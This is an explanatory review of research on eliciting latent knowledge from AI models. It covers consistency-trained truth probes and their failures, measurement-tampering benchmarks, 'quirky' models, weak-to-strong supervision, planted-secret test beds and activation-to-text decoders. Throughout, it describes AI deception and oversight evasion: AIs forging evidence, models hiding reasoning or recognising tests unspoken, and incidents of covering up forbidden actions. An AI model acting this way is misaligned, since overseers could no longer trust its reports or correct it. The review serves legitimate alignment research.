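A 2026 reply under Matolcsi's first post, apparently by Christiano, says that ARC now has clearer answers to some of Matolcsi's objections. In 2025 ARC still thought it might have to accept some facts about computation without explanation, such as a queen being worth nine pawns. It now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone and to accept only facts about the outside data. It also no longer sees a need to decide which behaviours deserve explaining, because a single explanation about as large as the network should cover its whole learned structure. The reply acknowledges that these changes make the plan look much more ambitious, but they also make it easier to refute.

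ELK in its original form remains unsolved, and nobody has shown that solving it is impossible. ARC has stopped looking for a better reporter penalty and is working on a more general problem whose solution might also solve ELK. The counterexamples contributed to this change, but none was decisive on its own.

Christiano became ARC's executive director in 2026. His *Returning to ARC* (2026) describes the new work as two bets. The first is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he gives less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. If the work is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know this within six to twelve months.

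## Truth probes trained on consistency, and the proof against them

The counterexamples to ELK start from human labels, which a human simulator can match as well as an honest reporter can. Burns, Ye and colleagues at Berkeley and Peking University therefore tried to do without labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), they trained probes to read truth directly from a language model's internal activity. They treated ELK as a practical problem to work on with existing models and set the worst-case standard aside.

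In a companion post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Collin Burns explained the larger hope that a method that needs no labels might recover what a superhuman model believes, even when people can't label its answers because they don't understand them.

### Scoring a probe without an answer key

Burns and colleagues call their method contrast-consistent search (CCS). They turn each yes-no question into two texts, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". They run the language model on both and record its activations, a long list of numbers for each text. They then subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't just detect which word comes last. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and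 converts the total into a probability that the text is true.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise this quantity, averaged over all the questions:

*loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²*

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second is small only when at least one of the probabilities is close to 0. Without the second term, a probe could answer 0.5 to everything and get a perfect score.

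Suppose a probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "Are cats mammals? No" a probability of 0.2. The first term of the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)², or 0.01, and the second is 0.2², or 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. The probe's overall probability for "yes" is the average of 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.85.

| p(yes) | p(no) | First term | Second term | Loss | Overall answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
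| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 85% yes |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 15% yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% yes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | 50% yes |

The first two rows have the same loss but opposite answers, so a probe that gets every question wrong can have the same loss as one that gets every question right. Burns and colleagues measured each probe's accuracy with its answers as given and with them reversed, then kept the better result, so they did use one piece of information from the answer key. They suggest that conjunctions could supply this information instead. A true statement joined to a false one by "and" is false, so such sentences should show which of the probe's two groups contains the false statements.

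"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The averages exclude one model because it had been trained on most of the datasets. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the model directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. CCS was also about half as sensitive to the wording of the question as asking directly.

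A gain of four points is modest, but Burns and colleagues mainly wanted to know what a model represents when its output is false. To mislead the models, they put a list of wrongly answered questions before each new one. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed accurate, at 83.8%. The gap suggests that the model represented correct answers even when it gave wrong ones. However, Burns and colleagues found that a list of correct answers had much the same effect, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar format rather than the wrong answers.

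### Random probes and twenty directions

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Fabien Roger reran the CCS experiments. He confirmed that a single probe could handle many datasets at once, so CCS was not just finding a different quirk in each. But he also found that untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. This is possible because the scoring allows a probe's answers to be flipped, so accuracy never falls below 50%. Training therefore improves accuracy by less than a comparison with a 50% baseline would suggest.

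Roger then trained a series of probes, each of which had to ignore the directions the earlier ones had used. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%, and the twentieth probe was still nearly as good as the first. Burns had hoped that a model would contain only a few features that behave like truth, so that a little extra information could pick out the model's own beliefs. Roger thought this result made those beliefs harder to identify.

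He also found that some trained probes had a higher loss on new questions than a probe that outputs 0.4 for everything, which has a loss of 0.2. This was often because they classified both "Yes" and "No" as true.

One of the paper's authors replied under the post and agreed with most of it. The author pointed out that going from 75% to 95% accuracy removes four fifths of the errors, and argued that twenty directions needn't mean twenty different features. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a thousand-dimensional space, many planes will separate them and give roughly the same answers. Roger had found one direction whose removal reduced every probe to guessing, which the author took as a sign that there is only one such feature.

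The number of directions matters less than whether the probes ever disagree, but these datasets can't settle whether they do. Two probes that are each right 92% of the time must agree on at least 84% of the questions, even if one tracks truth and the other tracks what people believe. The disagreements that matter for ELK are on questions people would get wrong.

### Why any labelling can score perfectly

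In December 2023, a group at Google proved that the loss doesn't single out truth at all. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, start with any way of sorting the questions into two groups, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. They define a probe that does the following:

- For a question in the first group, it gives the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text a probability of 0.
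- For a question in the second group, it gives the "Yes" text 0 and the "No" text 1.

The probabilities in each pair add up to 1, so the first term of the loss is zero. One probability in each pair is always 0, so the second term is also zero. The probe has a perfect score, and its overall answer to every question is just the group the question belongs to.

The proof needs nothing else, and it works for any grouping, including one made by tossing coins. A thousand questions allow 2^1000 groupings, or about 10^301, and each has a probe with zero loss. (The probes that Burns and colleagues used never output exactly 0 or 1, so they can only get close to zero.)

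A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any grouping, there is another probe with the same loss whose answers follow that grouping. In the example about cats, swapping 0.9 and 0.2 leaves the loss at 0.05 but changes the answer from 85% to 15%, and someone could make this swap for whichever questions they liked. Farquhar and colleagues use a slightly different operation and a corrected loss, because the original loss favours low probabilities for no good reason.

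The theorem refutes the principled argument for Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which was that a low loss is evidence that a probe has found truth.

The theorem doesn't show that CCS fails in practice. Burns and colleagues had claimed that few other features *in a language model* are likely to be this consistent. The theorem instead covers every possible grouping, and nearly all of these correspond to nothing in the model's activations. A linear probe may be unable to express most of them, at least on a large enough dataset. Farquhar and colleagues say they proved only that such probes exist. Which one training finds depends on its inductive bias, as it does for the reporters in ELK, and finding out takes an experiment.

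### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Their first experiment used film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added the word "Banana" to the end of half the questions, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. A probe that detected only "Banana" would have a high loss, because both texts in a pair end with the same word. To get a low loss, it has to combine the added word with the answer before it:

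| End of the text | Probability of being true |
|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 |
| negative. Banana | 0 |
| positive. Shed | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 1 |

This probe calls every "Banana" review positive and every "Shed" review negative, whatever the reviewer wrote.

Farquhar and colleagues trained CCS probes on reviews 50 times, each with different random starting weights. When they added words to the reviews, the probes' accuracy at classifying sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance, and a substantial number of the probes sorted the reviews by the added word with 100% accuracy. Two standard methods that ignore consistency also sorted the reviews by the added word.

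A word like "Banana" would not end up in a real dataset by accident, so the next experiment added an opinion instead. The text introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and ended with her view of the review, chosen at random to be positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's view and did poorly at classifying the review itself. In a third experiment, Alice never stated a view on the question, but earlier examples showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes answered questions about companies as Alice would and were accurate about everything else. The standard methods mostly gave the right answers this time.

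The effect was weaker in a model trained to follow instructions. Alice had to give her opinion several times before the effect showed clearly, and her dislike of capitalism did not visibly change accuracy.

Probes trained with labels did well throughout, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews. CCS had found a more prominent feature instead.

In the Alice experiments, the probe may only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word in the answer. That doesn't require the model to represent anybody's beliefs, so Farquhar and colleagues warn against treating the result as an example of a human simulator. They still expect beliefs to cause trouble for better methods. A capable model can probably represent what many different people think, and each person's beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth, so adding more consistency requirements might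 not help.

### What the consistency term was doing

If consistency doesn't pick out truth, it is odd that CCS worked as well as it did. Another method that Burns and colleagues tested in the original paper offers a clue. It takes the difference between the two texts' activations in each pair and uses the direction in which these differences vary most. This method ignores consistency, but it was right 70.1% of the time, only about one point below CCS.

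*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) tested the two terms of the CCS loss separately on Llama 2 7B, using five datasets on which CCS does well. Probes trained on the confidence term alone were 81% to 100% accurate, compared with 60% to 70% for the consistency term alone. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. In well-made pairs of opposite statements, truth is often one of these directions because little else differs between the two statements.

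When something else does differ, CCS may find that instead. The task in the COPA dataset is to choose which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third, and CCS averaged only 59% on it. Schouten and Bloem found that the most prominent direction tracked whether the event was pleasant. For "The host served dinner to his guests", it separated "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious". The second most prominent direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time. This is better evidence than "Banana" that the problem matters in practice, because nobody had added the distraction deliberately.

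The result of their method is less trustworthy when several directions stand out, as in COPA. If one direction stands out clearly from the rest, the pairs probably isolate a single feature, though it could still be the wrong one.

### Label-free methods since 2025

Researchers still use CCS, mostly for comparison. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, tests it but uses labels to decide which end of the scale means "true". *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) builds new measures on it. CCS probes can also be unstable. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), only 70 of 100 CCS runs reached 90% accuracy on generic questions, and even a direction that worked on those questions was affected by changes over a long conversation.

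The best-known successor uses a model's outputs instead of its activations. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which Burns co-wrote, describes a search for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. These labels were correct for 77% of school mathematics problems, compared with 67% for CCS, and for 91% of questions about common misconceptions, compared with 63%.

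But the new method also relies on consistency, and a set of popular errors can be consistent too. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), including Roger, tested several methods on harder data, including CCS and a relative of the new method that needs less compute. To pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, they added a sentence saying that a professor favoured one of the two, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for most methods. Unusual punctuation usually lowered it by less than five points and a change of tense by less than two, which fits the idea that the damage depends on how prominent the distraction is to the model. A published repair for CCS, which groups similar activations and rescales each group separately, made no appreciable difference.

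Canavan and colleagues also used real statements by politicians and asked whether each was factually correct. For almost every method, the answers matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. Some of these methods were trained on labels for easy questions, so a few reliable labels didn't solve the problem. When the researchers mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no right answer, the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. One method marked every liberal opinion as correct, according to their blog post *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

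Combining many probes, or mixing CCS with labels from easier tasks, sometimes helped, but nothing worked reliably. Canavan and colleagues caught these failures only because they had the right answers. Someone using such a method to check whether an AI system was breaking the law in ways that people can't see would not have those answers, and might not learn that the probe was tracking something other than truth until after the harm had occurred.

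## How experimental groups responded to the human simulator argument

Probes trained without labels were one attempt to get around the human simulator. Other groups kept the labels and responded in three ways. Some built test beds, artificial settings where they would see the failure if it happened. Some measured how often a model copies its supervisor's mistakes. Others set the worst case aside and worked on methods that usually help. Several groups did more than one of these.

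The full counterexample is hard to reproduce in an experiment. It requires a model that knows something people have no labels for and represents it in concepts people lack, but an experimenter needs the right answers to score the result. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, call it impractical to experiment on questions that human experts can't answer, because nobody could tell whether a method had worked. Experimenters usually hide the right answers instead, as in the debate experiments. This imitates missing labels but not missing concepts, because the experimenters had to understand the questions to label them.

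### The vault as a computer program

Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, turned the story of the diamond into code. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) generated thousands of short Python programs in which the vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. Code for a robber and a protector acts on the vault, and the program then measures the hardness of the hardest object, the shine of the shiniest, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock after other code has overwritten the functions that report the shine and the description, so all three measurements look fine even though the diamond is gone.

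Roger and colleagues call this measurement tampering. They trained a model to predict the measurements, as the predictor in ELK forecasts the video, and then tried to turn it into a detector of whether the diamond was still there. They had 5,000 trusted programs, built from simple actions that can't tamper with the measurements, and 20,000 untrusted ones. The diamond was safe and all the measurements looked good in 40% of the untrusted programs. In another 10%, the measurements looked good but the diamond was gone. The methods they tested had no labels distinguishing these two cases.

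They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen genuine case above a randomly chosen fake one. This measure is called AUROC, and guessing gives 0.5. Three further datasets had the same structure:

| Dataset | Measurements | How they can mislead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Hardness, shine, printed description | Code leaves a decoy or overwrites the functions | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
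| Stories about an AI with a profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank, the transaction records | The AI forges the evidence | Three techniques beat the baselines, but none came near perfection |
| Edited texts | Three properties of the edited text | Unrelated edits produce similar properties | Two techniques beat the baselines |
| Program correctness | Results of test cases | A wrong program happens to pass | No technique beat the simplest baselines |

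Like the repair ARC proposed for false alarms, the best technique on the stories and the edited texts relies on failed tampering leaving inconsistent measurements. Roger and colleagues train a probe to recognise these cases from the model's internal activity. They then apply it to cases where all the measurements look good, hoping that successful tampering produces similar internal activity.

How well this worked on the vault is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. In one place the four techniques almost match a probe trained on the true answers, and in another none of them comes close. The failure on program correctness has two plausible explanations. The model was poor at predicting the test results, so it may not have had the information the detector was supposed to extract. An innocent bug also makes a program pass some tests and fail others, so inconsistent results there aren't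 a sign of tampering.

The scores also exclude programs in which the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have looked good without it. These made up half of the generated data. Roger and colleagues dropped them from the test set because a detector of tampering and a detector of diamonds would both discourage an AI from tampering, and they didn't want to penalise either. That is reasonable, but it means the scores don't show how often a detector would raise an alarm when the diamond was still there. Roger and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach can't distinguish an AI that defends the measurements against an outside attacker from one that fakes them. Matolcsi made much the same objection to ARC's plan two years later.

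Roger and colleagues took the human simulator seriously when they chose which methods to allow. On some of the datasets, a developer could get the right answer by asking a good chatbot, and GPT-4 had supplied the "true" answers for the stories. But they thought that, in the hard cases that matter, asking would probably elicit "humans think there is a diamond", because language models have read so much about what humans think. They therefore worked with smaller models trained on the measurements.

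Still, anyone can run one of these programs and look for the diamond, so the experiment hid the labels but did not involve a concept that people lack. The tampering came from templates that people wrote by hand, not from an AI trained to evade the detectors. Roger and colleagues expected their techniques to "seriously fail in some core measurement tampering cases".

They had also changed the claim, aiming for what they call average-case narrow ELK, a method that usually gives right answers about concrete outcomes that people understand. Such answers might be enough for an AI that runs a power plant, but not for one that does alignment research using intuitions it can't explain. The power plant's worst ordinary failures, such as buying electricity and pretending to have generated it, are easy to describe and can be measured. Roger and colleagues chose tampering because it had "the best product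 of tractability and importance", since failed attempts leave traces that other kinds of hidden knowledge might not.

### Models that make mistakes for Bob

The 2021 report on ELK did not settle which reporter ordinary training would produce. Mallen and colleagues at the University of Washington and the research group EleutherAI built models in which they could observe something similar.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" describes 96 "quirky" models, made by training eight language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of questions. A quirky model answers correctly when the name Alice appears in the question and makes a systematic mistake when the name Bob appears. In arithmetic, for example, the model accepts a sum for Bob if its first digit is one too high, such as 21 + 34 = 65. When a question for Bob is about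 whether one sentence contradicts another, the model looks only for words like "not" and "never".

The researchers then trained linear probes on Alice's questions alone, where the correct answer always matches the answer the model has learned to give. A probe could therefore have learned to detect either the correct answer or the model's answer, just as a reporter in ELK could have learned either to translate or to simulate. Bob's questions distinguish the two possibilities because the two answers can differ there.

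Probes that read a network's middle layers mostly still gave the correct answer when the model itself gave Bob's. Probes on later layers sometimes gave Bob's answer instead. A developer would have to pick a layer without being able to test the probe on Bob's questions, so Mallen and colleagues suggest the earliest layer at which a probe does nearly as well on Alice's questions as the best probe does.

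To measure success, they used the share of a performance gap that a probe recovers:

*gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)*

The floor comes from a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling from one trained on the true answers to Alice's questions. The best probing method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe scored an AUROC of 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87.

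Results varied widely around these averages. The best probe recovered 92% of the gap on product reviews but only 40% on science questions. On two datasets the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes, so there was hardly any gap to recover. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% when it trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it trained on everything, as its inventors had intended.

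Mallen and colleagues also tested a simple version of ARC's idea of flagging answers that a model produces for unusual reasons. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flagged any later question whose outputs were far from the usual pattern. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

That figure is accurate, but it overstates how well the detectors spot false answers. The test measured how well a detector picked out Bob's questions, whether or not the model's answer was false. On questions about capitals and authors, where the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes, one of the two best detectors still scored about 0.9. It was probably reacting to something other than false answers, and the name Bob is an obvious candidate. A detector may not have such a cue to rely on in a deployed model.

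The experiment is an incomplete answer to the human simulator argument, because Bob's mistakes are simple rules that the experimenters wrote down and every question has a known answer. But it does show that the ambiguity between "true" and "what I am about to say" can resolve in favour of truth without anyone forcing it to.

Mallen and colleagues justify continuing by arguing that a method can be useful even if it is no more accurate than existing sources, "as long as its errors are *decorrelated*" with theirs. If a human reviewer and a probe each miss 10% of false answers, and their mistakes are independent, only 1% will get past both. This is a good argument for probes in general, but it fails for the reporter that ELK is about. A perfect human simulator makes the same mistakes as the human, so adding it to human review would catch nothing new.

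### Do strong students copy weak teachers?

Collin Burns, who had helped invent contrast-consistent search, was at OpenAI by 2023. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) replaced the human supervisor with a small, weak model. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, including the mistaken ones. If the strong model ended up more accurate than its supervisor, it must have used knowledge of its own.

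They also measured success by the share of an accuracy gap that the strong model recovered. Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 90% of the time if trained on true labels. If it reaches 75% with the supervisor's labels, it has recovered half the gap, while a model that copied the supervisor perfectly would stay at 60% and recover none of it.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training |
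|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | About half, for GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% with supervisors close to the student |
| Predicting which chatbot replies people prefer | About 10%, and almost never more than 20% |

The last row matters most in practice, because companies use models of that kind to train their chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human approval alone would probably work poorly for superhuman models.

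Unlike most experimental papers, "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" named the human simulator and looked for it. It found signs that the student was learning to copy its supervisor during training. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language questions, stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the gap between the supervisor and a student trained on the true answers, but this isn't a usable method because finding the peak requires those answers.

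With ordinary training, students also agreed with their supervisors at rates that were often well above the supervisors' accuracy. If a supervisor answers 70% of yes-no questions correctly, a student that is always right will agree with it 70% of the time, so a student that agrees 80% of the time must be repeating some of its mistakes.

Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that large models have difficulty imitating small models' errors, at least with limited data. In follow-up tests with artificial errors, the student did better when the errors were harder to imitate.

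They also reduced the copying by adding a training term that rewards the student for keeping its own confident predictions when the supervisor's labels differ. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical share recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. For the smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. The method depends on the student's confident predictions being true. If a model is most confident in what a person would say, the same term will strengthen that answer instead.

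A theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), fits these findings. It traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective, and recommends against training the strong model too long on the weak model's labels. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the strong model outperforms the weak one by at least the amount they disagree. The theorem doesn't rule out a strong model that copies the weak one perfectly, in which case the guaranteed improvement is zero.

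Burns and colleagues concede that, with unlimited data, fitting the weak labels should lead to perfect imitation, as the counterexample predicts. Their encouraging results come from training that stops long before that point, with students that aren't especially good at imitating their teachers. GPT-4 learned from a vast amount of text by people, but not by GPT-2-level models. A future model will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so the finding that bigger students copy their teachers less could reverse when the teachers are people. They say the imitation problem is "only partially captured by our setup".

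"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" lists a second weakness, which is that human answers to many of the test questions were probably in GPT-4's training text, at least indirectly, so the knowledge may have been easy to bring out. As a check, the paper reports an experiment in which AlexNet, an early image classifier, supervised newer models that had learned from unlabeled images. The newer models clearly outperformed AlexNet. This addresses the worry about training text, but the models still had to name ordinary categories of things in photographs.

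Burns and colleagues say they continued with an imperfect analogy because earlier work had either addressed the core problem in theory or experimented on models that people could already supervise. They wanted a set-up that allowed fast trial and error on something closer to the real problem, and planned to remove the remaining differences one by one.

### Secrets that people can state

Since 2025, a common test bed has been a model with a planted secret. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play a version of the party game Taboo, in which it gives hints about a particular word without ever using it. The word appears nowhere in the training data or the instructions, so the model has to infer it from the examples.

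Some of the methods that recovered the word only questioned the model. Others examined its internal activity, for instance with the "logit lens", which converts the activity at an intermediate layer into the words the model would produce if the computation stopped there. Cywiński and colleagues call this a proof of concept and want the methods tested on more complex models.

One advantage of this set-up over the quirky models is that nobody ever showed the model the answer. But an experimenter chose the secret, a single English word. The logit lens can only return items from the model's vocabulary, so it suits a one-word secret but would be much less useful for a discovery about transistors that no language has a word for.

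Later methods mostly use similar tests. *MechELK* (2026) tests a new framework for drawing out hidden knowledge on three open models, using 817 questions that invite popular but false answers, and on quirky models. The main measure is how often the extracted answer matches the known one. The paper describes the quirky data as 1,200 factual questions, which doesn't match the original datasets, so its results on that data are hard to compare with Mallen and colleagues'. Methods can improve on tests like these for years without anyone learning how well they work when there is no known answer.

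Some researchers train the model itself to disclose what it knows. *Split Personality Training* (2026) gives a model a second persona for this purpose. The argument is that the persona has direct access to the model's internal states, whereas an outside decoder must be trained to interpret them. There is also evidence that models explain their own computations better than other models do.

Training a model to admit misconduct runs into the same problem as the first round of the builder-breaker game. A trainer can tell a full confession from a partial one only when they already know what the model did. A model that reports everything it did wrong therefore earns the same reward as one that reports only what investigators would find out anyway. The two differ only on misconduct that no investigator would discover, which the trainer can't label. Such training may still be well worth doing, because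 people would recognise most misconduct if someone pointed it out.

### Turning internal activity into text

Two earlier approaches, LatentQA and Activation Oracles, train a separate decoder to interpret a model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presented a method that needs no labelled examples.

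The method uses two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns a list of activations into text. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the original list from that text alone. The researchers train the pair together and reward them when the prediction is close. The reward can be high only if the text carries a lot of information about the model's internal state.

This is close to one of the most popular ideas in ARC's 2022 contest, and the same objection applies. The two copies could communicate in a code hidden in text that looks like an explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their training explicitly rewards readable or faithful text.

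In practice, the texts were readable and became more informative during training in all three Claude models the team measured. The verbalizer starts as a copy of a language model, so ordinary English may be the easiest thing for it to write. The worst-case standard had ruled out a method that proved useful four years later. The counterexample still applies, since more training or a more capable pair could drift into a code, but it now serves as a warning about what to check for.

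Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the model learned that the engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It refused to blackmail him, and its output never mentioned that the situation might be staged. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the tool's description of the model's internal activity included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In ten of 16 evaluations, the tool found signs more than 5% of the time that the model recognised a test, but in most evaluations the model's output almost never mentioned this.

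This case is better evidence than a planted secret, because the researchers didn't know the answer in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to support their readings with other methods, such as checking whether the model behaved differently when they changed the prompt. In another test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and did better with the tool than without it.

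Even so, "I think this is a test" is an easy thought to understand. If a model's reasoning depends on a concept that English has no word for, the verbalizer has to paraphrase it. The reward measures how useful the paraphrase is to the reconstructor, but a human reader might interpret it differently.

Lindsey (December 2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. The team now favours research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One priority is using monitors that inspect a model's internal activity to catch misaligned reasoning it doesn't put into words.

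Lindsey's reasons come mostly from recent models and incidents, not from the vault. Models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch less than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked outside systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions in real incidents, and investigating these often depends on finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

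Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. Its post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions the team can test. Both teams have in effect left worst-case problems to others. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that nobody can put a model in every possible situation, so the company relies on proxies and studies how well they carry over. The British government's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still "poorly understood".

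### The ingredient still missing

None of these studies contains the whole counterexample, but they fall short of it in different ways.

| Study | Right answers | Concepts | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roger and colleagues | Known, but hidden from the method | Human | New methods, and a narrower claim |
| Mallen and colleagues | Known, but hidden from the method | Human | Evidence on a question the argument had left open |
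| Burns and colleagues | Known, but hidden from the student | Human, though the weak supervisor may lack some | A new method, and a measure of copying |
| Cywiński and colleagues | Chosen by the experimenters | Human, a single word | None |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Unknown in the audit, so checked by other means | Human, at least as far as anyone could tell | A useful method that the worst-case standard had rejected |

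Narrowing a claim is a legitimate reply to a counterexample, as long as people remember that the claim is narrower. A detector that usually flags when someone has faked three measurements is useful for running a power plant. Roger and colleagues don't cite such a detector as progress on models whose concepts humans don't share, and doing so would be a mistake.

The Taboo experiment set out to compare tools, so the "none" in the last column isn't a criticism of it. But the human simulator argument is compatible with people extracting a secret they would recognise on sight, so even consistent success with planted secrets does not affect the argument.

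A better test seems possible, because only the supervisor has to lack the concept, and the experimenter can have it. Mallen and colleagues point to "sandwiching", in which non-experts supervise a model and experts score the result. Burns and colleagues propose an extreme version as a check on their own work, with third-grade children supervising today's strongest models. A child labeling answers to algebra problems would have no concept of a variable, but the experimenter would have an answer key. Language models are also trained on plenty of what children say and write, so the model would already have a representation of its supervisor to imitate, unlike GPT-4 when supervised by a GPT-2-level model.

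Chess is the closest published result to this, since a small model that can't see a tactic arguably lacks the concept. With the weakest supervisors, the strong student recovered almost none of the gap in chess, and for a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share. That could have other causes, and Burns and colleagues improved the results by using models of intermediate size as stepping stones. Still, the chess results are a reason to run the experiment with children before trusting the better figures from the language questions.

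## Learning goals from behaviour: two impossibility results and their limits

Debate and ELK both start from what people can judge. Another line of research tries to infer people's goals from their behaviour. The best-known obstacle to this is a theorem with a one-line proof, which needed no experiment to establish, though it is less clear how much the theorem matters in practice.

### Working backwards from choices

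Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. In chess the reward is obvious: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. But Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that nobody knows what reward function to write down for scrambling an egg. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with the behaviour of someone who is good at the task and searches for a reward function that would explain it. An AI system can then pursue that reward in situations the person never faced.

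Inferring people's goals from their behaviour requires a theory of how they choose. Most methods assume that people take the best action, or that they are noisily rational, meaning that they take better actions more often. But people make systematic mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An AI that assumes rationality might conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep over the deadline and then miss it. To avoid this, the AI has to infer the student's goal and mistake at the same time.

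### Three explanations for a cup of tea

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's reasoning, habits and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

Suppose someone always chooses tea over coffee. At least three pairs explain this:

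| Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner | Choice | What a helpful robot should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Tea | Tea |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Tea | Coffee |
| 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the rewards are | Tea | Either |

Watching for another year wouldn't help, because all three pairs predict tea every time. Offering other drinks wouldn't help either, since anyone can extend each pair to cover the new choices. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same behaviour. Christiano had already made a similar point in a 2015 essay.

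The ambiguity can cause large losses. If the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, a robot that guesses wrong loses 2, and one that flips a coin loses 1 on average. No strategy guarantees a smaller average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show more generally that, whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

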